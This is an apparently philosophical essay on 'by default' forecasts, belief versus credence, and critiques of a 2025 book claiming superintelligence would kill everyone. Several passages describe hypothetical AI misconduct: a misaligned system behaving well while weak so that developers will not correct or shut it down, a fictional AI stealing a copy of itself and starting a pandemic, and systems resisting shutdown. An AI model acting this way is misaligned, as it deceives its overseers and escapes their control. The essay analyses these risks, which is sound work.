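In the last of these, "default" includes a lot of human effort. Its supporters could accept Cotra's claim that takeover is likely without specific countermeasures and add that ordinary institutions will supply them. In the worked example, they would put the risk at 0.97 without S and expect S in 92% of futures. Someone who agreed on the 0.97 but expected S in only 8% of futures could call the situation doom by default. Although their slogans sound like opposing claims about AI, the two would be disagreeing about what companies and governments will do.

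"By default" has another meaning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

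The recommendation is close to a working default, since people could follow it while giving some credence to the opposite view. Narayanan and Kapoor support it partly by arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. Someone who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence soon could follow their advice and still put P(C given B) at 0.9. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of advanced systems, so they disagree with Bostrom about more than timing.

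### Tasks that fail by default

One defence of high p(doom) estimates relies on a distinction between tasks that usually succeed and tasks that usually fail. In a default-success task, such as a commercial flight, accidents are rare because several things have to go wrong together. In a default-failure task, such as running a new program for the first time, any one of several faults is enough to cause failure, even if the others are fixed. Tasks tend to fail by default when nobody has done them before or when an intelligent adversary is trying to make them fail.

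The argument is directed at people who call a high p(doom) overconfident because the future is hard to predict. If building superintelligence fails by default, then not understanding how to do it makes failure more likely. If a company's security engineers don't understand its software, the possibility that their warnings are mistaken is no reason to feel safer. The charge of overconfidence is also no guide to how far to lower an estimate, since people make it against estimates of 10% as well as 90%.

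A calculation supports most of this. Suppose a project succeeds only if ten independent parts all work, each with probability 0.8. The chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Now suppose the engineers think each part is equally likely to have a 0.7 or a 0.9 chance of working, with the same figure applying to all ten. The chance of success is then the average of 0.7¹⁰ and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.19. The uncertainty improves the odds somewhat, but failure is still likely. The argument includes a similar adjustment, in a sketch where a researcher's favoured model gives a 99% chance of a bad outcome and she lowers her overall estimate to 90% because some surprises, such as a breakthrough in reading AI systems' goals, would help.

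A less convincing part of the defence is the claim that 90% is not much harder to justify than 10%, since the usual extinction risk from a new technology is close to zero and even 10% is far above it. On the decibel scale, going from one in a million to 10% takes about 50 decibels of evidence, and going on to 90% takes another 19. So most of the evidence needed to reach 90% is needed just to reach 10%. But the last 19 decibels require evidence that is 81 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and people who have made a good case for 10% may have no further evidence nearly that strong.

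The defence also cites people who gave a 90% chance of disaster from covid in February 2020 and were right about the outcome, though wrong about many details. A fair test would also count the confident predictions of disaster that failed. The argument assumes that superintelligence is a default-failure task, which its opponents can dispute.

### Evidence for one default over another

A natural way to choose a default is to look at how similar things have turned out. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended placing a case in the narrowest class for which there are usable statistics. The class of superintelligent systems has no members, so a wider class is needed, and superintelligence belongs to several. It would be a new technology, and humanity has survived every new technology so far. It would also be a first attempt at something difficult, and first attempts often fail.

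Bacchus and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem. Fred has high cholesterol, and 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease. He also smokes heavily, and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. Neither class contains the other, so the rule about narrower classes doesn't help. One well-known method then allows any probability from 0 to 1. Bacchus and colleagues think this is inappropriate, because Fred's doctor still has to decide what to do. They would combine the two figures instead. That seems reasonable for 15% and 9%. For superintelligence, the classes might suggest 1% and 90%, and the combined figure would mostly reflect how the forecaster weighted them.

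Flying came to succeed by default because engineers could study crashes and correct their mistakes. Building superintelligence might also come to succeed by default if people can find the important faults in weaker systems and the corrections still work in stronger ones.

Suppose the probability that a new generation of AI systems has fewer dangerous faults than the last is 0.8 if safe superintelligence is a default-success task and 0.4 if it is a default-failure task, independently each time. Three improvements in a row are then eight times as likely under default-success. Someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of default-failure should move to 9 to 8, which is a credence of about 0.53 in default-failure.

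Bostrom described a way this evidence could be worthless. A system with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, because it expects developers to correct it or shut it down if it misbehaves. Its observed faults would then decline under either hypothesis. If the probability of a decline is 0.8 under both, three declines leave the odds at 9 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI systems important work only after the systems have proved reliable at less important work. That protects against systems that are careless or take instructions too literally, but much less against a system that behaves well only while it is weak.

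The best evidence would therefore come from methods that still work on a system that is trying to look safe, such as reading its goals directly. For the other kinds of "alignment by default", the relevant evidence is how people behave. If a company delays a profitable release over a safety problem when no law requires it to, that gives some support to the view that commercial incentives are enough, while a release despite the problem counts against it.

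### Whether "by default" makes a claim untestable

Critics can object that "by default" makes a forecast impossible to disprove. If catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that someone must have intervened or that circumstances weren't normal.

The objection succeeds against some versions of the claim. If "countermeasures" means whatever turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, then "without countermeasures, there will be a catastrophe" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Kyburg and Teng complain of a similar habit among logicians, who start with default rules that seem right and then adjust the rules whenever they produce an unwanted answer. Someone who does this already knows the answer she wants, so she learns nothing from the rule.

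A forecaster can avoid the problem by listing the exceptions beforehand. Suppose she says that the risk is 0.97 unless developers have a method for reading a system's goals that independent researchers have checked. Someone then builds superintelligence without such a method, and humanity survives and stays in control. She had given this outcome a probability of 0.03, while a rival who put the risk at 0.1 had given it 0.9, or 30 times as much. The survival doesn't refute her forecast, but a listener who began with a credence of 0.9 in her view and 0.1 in the rival's should now have only about 0.23 in hers.

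Nobody may ever run that test, either because nobody builds superintelligence or because nobody survives to read the result. This is a limitation, but it doesn't make the claim empty. An electrician who knows about voltage and other wires can have good reason to believe that touching a particular live wire would kill her, even if nobody ever touches it. The claim about superintelligence likewise depends on smaller questions that people can test on existing systems, such as whether a system trained to behave well continues to do so when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

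People who treat AI as a normal technology also need to say beforehand what they would count as abnormal, for instance AI systems that keep operating for months after their owners have tried to shut them down. Otherwise they could describe every surprising new ability as something normal technologies do, and no evidence could count against their default.

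## Taking a hypothesis as true for a purpose

A forecaster who lists the exceptions to her default in advance tells people when she would give it up, but not what she thinks of it in the meantime. She may consider it very probable, simply believe it, or have decided to plan on it while doubting that it is true.

### Four attitudes to one claim

Suppose an official who advises a government on AI has a credence of, say, 0.9 that present methods can't keep a superintelligence under control. She then has a credence of 0.1 that they can, and she uses both numbers when she compares policies.

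If she outright believes the claim, she stops considering the possibility that the methods work and asks what the government should do given that they fail. She probably never decided to think this way. In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel explains that automatic processes usually settle what people take for granted, although a person can often switch back to a credence by considering how she might be mistaken. A believer can also be wrong in a way that someone with a credence can't. If the methods turn out to work, the official who believed they would fail was wrong, but an official with a credence of 0.9 that they would fail can reply that she had allowed for it. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, use this difference to argue that a belief can't just be a high credence.

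Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary. Suppose the official's credence is 0.4, and her minister asks for an emergency plan in case people lose control of AI. She can decide to take the claim as true while she writes the plan, even though she thinks it is probably false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen wrote a 1992 book about the difference between acceptance and belief. Palmira's *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* gives the example of Marie, a lawyer who has too little evidence to believe that her client is innocent but uses the client's innocence as a premise in her legal work.

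Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He adds that a person need not accept everything she believes. The official may believe that the minister will lose his job before anyone needs the plan, and still write it as if he will still be in office.

She could also merely suppose that the methods fail, perhaps to work out which ministry would notice first, then drop the supposition once she has followed it to its consequences. The line between supposing and accepting isn't sharp. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* describes the standard view as holding that supposing a claim involves accepting it temporarily, but Bratman denies that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence. In practice, she has gone beyond supposing if she acts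 on the result, for example by ordering backup generators for the ministry.

### Jeffrey's challenge

Some philosophers doubt that people need outright belief. In 1970 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that Frank Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief and used it to develop a better one, degrees of belief. Jeffrey hoped that something of value was left in the ordinary notion, but he couldn't clearly see what.

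The philosopher John MacFarlane makes a related complaint that belief explains action poorly. He describes Sam, who walks along a narrow board across a shallow ditch because his lunch is on the other side and he believes the board will get him there. If the board crossed a deep gorge, Sam might refuse to step on it even though he still believed it would hold. His credence that the board would hold, together with the length of the drop, would explain both choices, while his belief would explain only his choice to cross the ditch.

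The usual reply to Jeffrey is that belief makes reasoning manageable. In an example from Ross and Schroeder, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD to a shop on Canal Street. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is only an even chance that it will stop at Canal Street, and if it doesn't, he will have to pay a $5 fine. On average the Broadway train would cost him $4.50, so he takes the express.

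Renzo has ignored the chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and make him buy another. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, including it means considering four cases instead of two, and the average costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002. He would still take the express, so his choice doesn't show whether he believed the scanner would work or only thought it very likely. Ten such yes-or-no possibilities would give him 2,048 cases, too many to work through before the shop closes.

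Renzo can't first calculate whether each shortcut is worth taking, because that calculation would have shortcuts of its own to justify, and so on without end. A calculation without shortcuts would be as unmanageable as the one he was trying to avoid. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and that believing something at least partly consists in having such a disposition.

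Ross and Schroeder also think that people must be able to override the disposition. Sarah's friend Hannah has told her that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. If a guest with no allergies wants almond butter, Sarah can offer him the one on the right. When her nephew visits, who could die from eating peanuts, she gives him tuna, which she can recognise by sight. She has the same evidence about the sandwich on the right in both cases. On their account, she can still believe that it is almond butter, but the danger stops her from relying on that belief.

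Ross and Schroeder's opponents say that to believe a claim is to have a high enough credence to act on it in the circumstances. Ross and Schroeder answer with the example of Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On the opposing view, offering her the bet would make her stop believing it. That is hard to accept, so it seems better to say that a person can keep a belief while declining to rely on it. However, Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, argues that there are counterexamples to the rule that anyone who believes a claim is disposed to treat it as true. The reply to Jeffrey could still hold despite a few exceptions, provided that people who believe a claim are usually disposed to treat it as true.

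### The tennis match

Staffel shows that relying on a belief can save a lot of reasoning with little loss of accuracy. In one example, someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is.

| City | Credence that the match is there | Chance of rain if it is |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

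The full calculation multiplies each credence by the chance of rain in that city and adds the results:

0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772

If she takes it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, which she considers equally likely, she can average 0.7 and 0.9 in her head and get 0.8. The error is 0.028, within the 0.04 that Lindley's bound allows when the ignored possibility has a probability of 0.04. (How large a possibility one can safely ignore depends on the stakes as well.)

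Her reasoning combines an outright belief that the match is in one of two cities with credences about which city it is and whether it will rain. The official could do the same by taking it as given that present methods fail, and then assigning probabilities to how much warning the government would get.

### Credence 1 in a context

Several philosophers, including Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco, sum up this kind of view in the slogan "belief is credence 1 in context". On this view, the tennis fan's credence that the match is in New York or Boston is 1 while she works out the chance of rain. Ralph Wedgwood similarly distinguishes theoretical credences, which follow the evidence, from practical credences, which simplify the theoretical ones for use.

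The tennis fan's 1 applies only to the question she is working on, unlike the probability-one claim, which no evidence can shift. If she were about to buy a nonrefundable plane ticket, she would consider Los Angeles again, without having learned anything new about the match. She can do this because she still has her credence of 0.04 in Los Angeles.

Because she still has some credence in Los Angeles, she can also learn from new evidence. Suppose she finds an email from the organisers that is 20 times more likely if the match is in Los Angeles than if it is in either of the other cities. Her odds on Los Angeles rise from 1:24 to 20:24, a credence of about 0.45, and the chance of rain falls to about 0.48.

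The email would not help her, however, if she used it only within the simplified calculation. That calculation leaves out Los Angeles, so nothing she adds to it can make Los Angeles more likely. She has to compare the email with her original credences. An organisation that plans on a default has the same difficulty. If every forecast in the ministry assumes that present methods fail, none of the forecasts will show that those methods have started to work, so someone has to monitor this separately.

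### The cost of moving between contexts

When Los Angeles dropped out of the tennis example, the credences in New York and Boston rose from 0.48 to 0.5. Each was divided by 0.96, their combined total, which makes them add up to 1 and keeps their ratio the same. The tennis fan would do the same calculation if she learned that the match wasn't in Los Angeles. Staffel calls the procedure pseudo-conditionalization because the fan has only set that possibility aside. The economist John Harsanyi and, independently, Clarke proposed it as an account of how people's credences shift from one context to another.

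The procedure is easy with three cities, but a person has credences about many connected matters, and setting one possibility aside can affect all of them. Thirty yes-or-no claims have over a billion combinations. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that probabilistic inference is in general "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every problem as problems grow, and most experts doubt that one exists. Pseudo-conditionalization uses the same mathematics as ordinary updating, so Staffel argues that it takes just as much computation. If people had to do it whenever they formed or suspended a belief, their beliefs would save them much less effort than they were supposed to.

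Staffel also rejects the view that pseudo-conditionalization is an ideal that people should approach as closely as they can. She imagines a university that provides bicycles so that students can cross the campus faster, and then forbids them to ride faster than walking pace. That rule can't be right, because it defeats the purpose of the bicycles, and she thinks the same is true of a rule that stops beliefs from simplifying anything. This seems right about what to ask of people, but the full calculation can still be used to measure how much accuracy a shortcut loses.

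People must therefore use methods that take less computation, and these can leave their credences inconsistent. Suppose the tennis fan drops Los Angeles but doesn't adjust the other numbers. Her chance of rain is then 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.768, which happens to be closer to the right answer than 0.8. But the same method gives a 0.192 chance that it stays dry, so the two chances add up to only 0.96. If she sold one ticket for $76.80 that paid $100 if it rained, and another for $19.20 that paid $100 if it stayed dry, she would take in $96 and have to pay out $100 whatever the weather.

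A loss of $4 in $100 is small, as Staffel would expect. She points out that inconsistency comes in degrees, and that people who ignore only very improbable things usually lose only a little accuracy and a little money on bets. Simpler reasoning may be worth these losses.

Inconsistency can also arise between contexts. Staffel discusses evidence that people assign a higher total probability to buying a Volkswagen, a Porsche or some other particular make than to "buying a car". Similarly, a forecaster who assigns a probability to each of a dozen ways AI could cause a catastrophe may reach a higher total than if she had considered catastrophe as a single possibility. She should compare the two figures before basing plans on either.

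More recently, Kinney has tried to rescue pseudo-conditionalization. In *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, Kinney describes the puzzle behind a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People who see a cloudy sky raise their credence in rain with no apparent effort, so they must be doing something simpler than the full mathematics. Kinney's solution, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* (2025), relies on outright beliefs about which claims influence the probability of which others. If the tennis fan takes for granted that the umpire's name has no influence on the weather, she can leave the umpire out of every calculation about rain. The fewer influences she recognises, the fewer numbers she has to adjust. Kinney argues that pseudo-conditionalization is manageable on this model.

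Beliefs about how events are related deserve as much scrutiny as beliefs about single facts. Suppose a company has two safeguards against an AI system escaping, each of which fails 10% of the time. If an official assumes the failures are independent, she will put the chance of both failing at 1%. But if whatever defeats one safeguard always defeats the other, the true figure is 10%, and her estimate is ten times too low even though she was right about each safeguard separately.

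### Whether beliefs do the simplifying

Dinges (2021), in *Beliefs don’t simplify our reasoning, credences do*, thinks the reply to Jeffrey fails because credences simplify reasoning at least as well as beliefs do. On his view, someone with a high credence in a claim is already disposed to treat it as true, so she doesn't need a separate belief. One of his reasons is the tennis example. The fan ignores Los Angeles because the match is unlikely to be there, but she would hardly assert that it isn't. If believing something is like asserting it silently, then she doesn't believe the match isn't there, and a belief can't be what simplified her reasoning.

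Palmira replies that people often do assert things based on the odds, as when someone with a lottery ticket says "my ticket is a loser". Philosophers may find this assertion improper, but that doesn't show that people never make it or believe it. Palmira also objects more generally that a credence of 0.9 leaves open the possibility that the claim is false, so it can't by itself remove that possibility from the reasoning. Removing it takes an attitude that represents the claim as simply true. Belief can do this, but so can acceptance and imagination.

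Palmira seems right that a probability below 1 doesn't by itself exclude any possibility from consideration. The tennis fan also had to decide to leave Los Angeles out, or fall into the habit of doing so. But this is a weak defence of belief in particular, since the fan could have left it out just as well through acceptance. Someone planning around AI can therefore have the benefits of a simple assumption without persuading herself that it is true.

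Dinges has also argued that acceptance comes in degrees. The tennis fan's 0.5 for New York fits this idea, since her credence is 0.48 and she uses 0.5 only to make the sum easier. Similarly, if half the members of a committee put a risk at 0.3 and the other half at 0.9, they might agree to budget on 0.6, which none of them believes. The hypothesis in a working default can therefore be a probability, and people who use one still need to remember that the probability isn't their credence.

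### Rounding to certainty

Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, explains why people talk as if they were certain when they aren't. Someone who says "it's three o'clock" at 2:58 is speaking loosely, which is fine unless someone needs the exact time. Moss thinks "Jones smokes" works the same way. The speaker rounds her credence to the nearest certainty, and conveys that Jones's smoking is close enough to certain for the purposes of the conversation. "Smith believes that Jones smokes" is also loose, so it can be true if Smith's credence is 0.9.

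How close is close enough depends on the conversation, and Moss doubts that any simple threshold captures it. Some words raise the precision required, such as "exactly" for times and "absolutely" for claims. "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, but adding "fully" before "believe" makes it sound like a contradiction. Mentioning possible errors can also raise the precision required.

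Suppose the official has a credence of 0.97 that present methods won't keep a superintelligence under control, and she tells an interviewer that they won't. The interviewer asks whether she is certain, and she says no. She hasn't retracted her first statement, just as someone who says it's three o'clock doesn't retract that by admitting it isn't exactly three. The interviewer was asking for more precision than her first statement had offered.

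Loose speech can't excuse every flat statement, though. Someone who says it is three o'clock when it is one can't claim to have been rounding. With a credence of 0.4, the official is far from certain that the methods will fail, so she would mislead her listeners by saying that they will, even if it is sensible to plan for failure. She should say that the ministry is planning as if they will fail.

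### The four parts of a working default

A working default is a kind of acceptance, with some information attached so that people can tell what they have accepted and when to stop. It has four parts, which the official could fill in like this:

- Hypothesis: present methods can't keep a superintelligence under control.
- Purpose: writing the government's emergency plan.
- Credence retained: 0.4, which she revises as evidence comes in.
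- Defeaters: independent researchers show that they can reliably read a system's goals before anyone scales it up, or developers abandon present methods.

Either of two developments would end the default. If people could reliably read a system's goals, that would be evidence that the hypothesis is false. If developers abandoned their current methods, the hypothesis might still be true, but it would no longer be a useful guide to what they were building.

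Stating the purpose of an assumption helps keep people from using it for other decisions. The treasury shouldn't stop paying into the civil service pension fund because the emergency plan assumes that people lose control of AI. To decide whether to insure against that outcome, the treasury should ask the official how likely she thinks it is.

She also needs the credence to keep track of evidence that falls short of a defeater. Suppose an early system passes the safety test described earlier, which harmless systems are four times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. Her credence falls from 0.4 to about 0.14, though neither defeater has occurred. If she had recorded only the default, she could not tell how much weaker the case for it had become, and several more passes could follow without anyone reconsidering the plan. She could guard against this by adding another defeater, such as her credence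 falling below 0.05.

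## The dispute over "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

Critics mostly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares are too sure of the claim in the title of their 2025 book, and defenders reply that the critics have misread it. Much of the dispute consists of people comparing probabilities of different events.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

The title states only part of the condition. Kraus (2025) quotes the rest in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. The claim is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The claim does not cover a superintelligence built in a quite different way.

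Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, replies to a critical review of the book in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He says the book also claims that humanity could plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. In the earlier notation, the title implies that P(C given B) is near 1, while the claim that humanity could plausibly build superintelligence requires only that P(B) be well above 0.

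Yudkowsky and Soares are surer of some predictions than of others. *Resources for Introduction*, the opening page of their online supplement, has the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the passage that heading refers to, which gives the example of a lottery: anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose, even though nobody can predict the winning numbers. Similarly, they think it is very hard to say when things will happen, but call it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. According to Harms, they also consider the claim in their book's title an easy call, but not whether humanity will build superintelligence soon.

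Yudkowsky and Soares think that whether catastrophe comes depends on what people do. They propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. They would have no reason to propose this if they thought catastrophe was certain. Harms describes people with his views as predicting "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

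Yudkowsky has not always been so careful to add the condition. In a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and that survival was "unattainable". Kraus also reports that he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If AI could kill Roose only after someone built superintelligence, then P(B), the probability that someone builds it, would have to be at least 0.995. That would leave at most a 1 in 200 chance that a treaty, a technical obstacle or luck prevents it from being built. Someone could still campaign for a treaty at those odds, but a listener who concluded that Yudkowsky considers doom inevitable would be overstating his estimate by only half a percentage point.

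Some summaries of the book change the condition. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* gives the claim as "if anyone invents superintelligent AI", which leaves out the condition about methods. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) describes the argument as a claim that the "current trajectory" will kill everyone, which also assumes that nobody changes course. Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps both halves of the condition. A reader who expects developers to find much better methods could reject Understanding AI's version of the claim and accept the book's.

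### The complaint about inevitability

Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, welcomed the attention the book brought to AI safety. But he disagreed with the book that doom is inevitable, and thought presenting it as a "foregone conclusion" was unhelpful. He cited forecasts from 2022 in which AI researchers and people with good forecasting records put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.4% to 3%. He also argued that anyone certain of doom would treat all the benefits of AI as zero.

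"Inevitable" describes the book poorly, because its claim is conditional, as the "if" in the title shows. Perhaps Robinson meant that the outcome would be uncertain even if someone built superintelligence with today's methods, which would be a real disagreement. His figures don't settle it, though, because they are overall risks, which include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence or somebody builds it with better methods. A forecaster who put P(B) at 0.05 and P(C) at 0.03 would have a P(C given B) of 0.6, assuming again that C comes only through B.

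His point about benefits depends on what waiting would lead to. On the earlier scale (100 for superintelligence that goes well, 60 for a world without it), building now beats never building if P(C given B) is below 0.4. Suppose instead that waiting gives an even chance of finding a sound alignment method. If one is found, building is worth 90, and if not, nobody builds. Waiting is then worth 75, and building now is better only if P(C given B) is below 0.25. The benefits still matter, but the chance of having them later makes it harder to justify the risk now. Some opponents of a ban reply that enforcing it would give governments enough control over computing to make a permanent dictatorship more likely. If they are right, waiting is worth less than 75.

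Kraus engages more closely with the argument, and thinks it leaves three questions open:

- How hard is alignment? Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which favoured reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer was overseeing evolution who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes.
- Would a misaligned AI win? In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories could have stopped it.
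- What happens before superintelligence arrives? People might become alarmed and regulate AI, or use each generation of AI systems to make the next one safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of using AI systems to improve later ones by arguing that methods which work on a system too weak to kill everyone may fail on one that can. They compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus doesn't see why there should be such a sharp difference between the two kinds of system. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, responds to the charge of overconfidence by arguing that people who hope to use the time before superintelligence well are themselves too sure of what that period will be like.

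Kraus's doubts about how hard alignment is and how powerful a misaligned AI would be count against the title's claim. Public alarm does not necessarily count against it. If alarm led to a treaty or to quite different methods, the condition "anyone builds it" would not be met, and the title could still be true.

### Harms's defence

Harms thinks critics who call the book overconfident have mistaken its thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of it. Their own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and a reader can't get that experience from one short book. Harms says a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has probably made an error. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly treats the truth of the claim as the question that matters.

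This distinction is sound. An engineer who reports that a bridge will collapse is making a claim about the bridge, and she can be right even if her report doesn't prove it. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.1 in the title, and judges that the case for it is four times as likely to look this good if the title is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, a credence of about 0.31. She should be much more worried than before, but still far less sure than Yudkowsky. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes a similar shift, in which the reviewer became more worried about existential risk but was not convinced.

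However, Harms's defence doesn't cover everything in the book. Calling a prediction "easy" makes a claim about how confident a competent person can be in it. So Kraus and other critics who think the question is hard are disputing a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares did make, in addition to the one in the title.

### Five stages and 2.6%

Harms was answering a review by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger lists five things that must all go wrong for misaligned AI to kill or disempower everyone, estimates the chance of each given that the earlier ones have gone wrong, and multiplies the estimates. The table's last column contains different estimates, chosen only to show how much the result can change.

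| Stage | Bentham's Bulldog | Different estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Better alignment methods don't fix this | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No near miss makes people shut the systems down | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The systems are able to defeat humanity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All five | 0.026 | 0.24 |

Bentham's Bulldog finds even a 2.6% risk from misaligned AI worrying. He thinks it means misaligned AI is more likely to kill a person than a car accident is, and he wants the world to do far more about it. He also puts the chance of catastrophe through other routes, such as people misusing AI, at about 8%, which brings his total to around 10%.

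Even so, his 2.6% is the wrong number to compare with the book's title. His definition of catastrophic misalignment by default, quoted in a comment under Harms's reply, is that building superintelligence with roughly current methods would kill or disempower everyone. That is very nearly the book's thesis, and he gives it a probability of 0.3. If his 0.8 probability that the systems could defeat humanity is a separate factor, the figure is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The book's claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods, so the chance of better alignment methods or a worldwide shutdown shouldn't lower his credence in it. He and Yudkowsky still disagree a great deal, but using 2.6% makes him look about ten times more sceptical of the title than he is.

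### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations like this one the "multiple stage fallacy". In the best-known example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving Trump an even chance at each stage put his overall chance at about 2%, but he won the nomination.

According to Yudkowsky, people who estimate an event's probability by splitting it into stages tend to make three mistakes. They don't update enough on having reached each stage, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they give each stage a middling probability, which can make almost anything look unlikely once enough stages are multiplied together.

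The failure to update is the hardest to notice because people can fail to update even while sincerely trying to. In an example with 1,000 futures where people build superintelligent agents, alignment is hard in 300 and easy in 700. Ordinary training fails in 270 of the hard cases and 30 of the easy ones, or 300 in total, which matches the blogger's 0.3. If better methods would fail in 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones, they would fail in 310 of the 1,000 futures, or 0.31. But people need them only in the 300 futures where ordinary training has failed, and there they would fail in 219, or 0.73.

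Someone who gives a 0.3 chance that better methods fail may be estimating it across all futures, when the calculation needs the chance in futures where ordinary training has already failed. Replacing 0.3 with 0.73 raises the 2.6% to about 6.3%. Bentham's Bulldog says he did condition on the earlier failures, but nobody can tell from the number whether he succeeded. Asking why ordinary training had failed would help, since most of the likely reasons would also cause problems for better methods.

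Harms also thinks the five stages leave out several ways a catastrophe could happen. A single power-seeking system might threaten humanity even if nearly all the others were well aligned, or people might gradually lose control without any system seizing it. Bentham's Bulldog can add probabilities for these, as he did for misuse, but only for the possibilities he has thought of.

The different estimates in the table raise the result ninefold, though none of them is above 0.9. The changes aren't trivial, since three of them turn "probably not" into "probably". But the change that needs the most evidence is the move from 0.3 to 0.7, and evidence about five and a half times likelier on one view than the other would justify it. People who have read the same arguments often differ by that much.

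Splitting an argument into stages can just as easily make catastrophe look probable. Harms gives the example of someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If a 99% chance of survival feels about right for each year, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% risk of extinction. At 99.9% a year, the risk is under 10%. A 2.6% risk over the century would require a yearly figure of about 99.97%, and nobody can feel the difference between that and 99%. A constant 99% also ignores that surviving sixty of those years should raise one's confidence about the next.

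An old post on Slate Star Codex, the former blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, contains a different mistake. It starts from a survey of AI researchers and multiplies a 70% chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50% chance of superintelligence given human-level AI, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, to get a few per cent. But as worded, the 10% is also conditional on human-level AI, so the 50% doesn't belong in the calculation. Without it, the answer is 7% instead of 3.5%.

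Bentham's Bulldog is right that none of this makes multiplying probabilities a mistake. People also make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, when they hear a detailed story and forget that every part of it has to come true. Sable's takeover has many parts, although Yudkowsky and Soares offer it only as one example of how things might go.

### Claims without numbers

Critics can reply to Harms that a flat claim can't be checked the way forecasts usually are. If someone gives many claims a probability of 90%, other people can count how many come true. "Everyone dies" comes with no probability, and nobody would be alive to check it if it came true. 80,000 Hours lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

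However, a flat claim can be easier to show to be wrong than a probability. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Had he said 80%, he could now reply that he had allowed for survival. Shariatmadari adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, which seems correct. The failed prediction is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's word less, but it has no bearing on whether training gives AI systems the goals that developers intend.

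Shariatmadari also counts Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. But programmers spent years fixing the fault, so anyone who said that computers would fail unless people fixed them may have been right.

A forecast that includes a probability may still be impossible to check. Understanding AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who sees a "25 percent chance that things go really really badly". His forecast doesn't define the event, unlike the book's title, which predicts that everyone dies but gives no probability.

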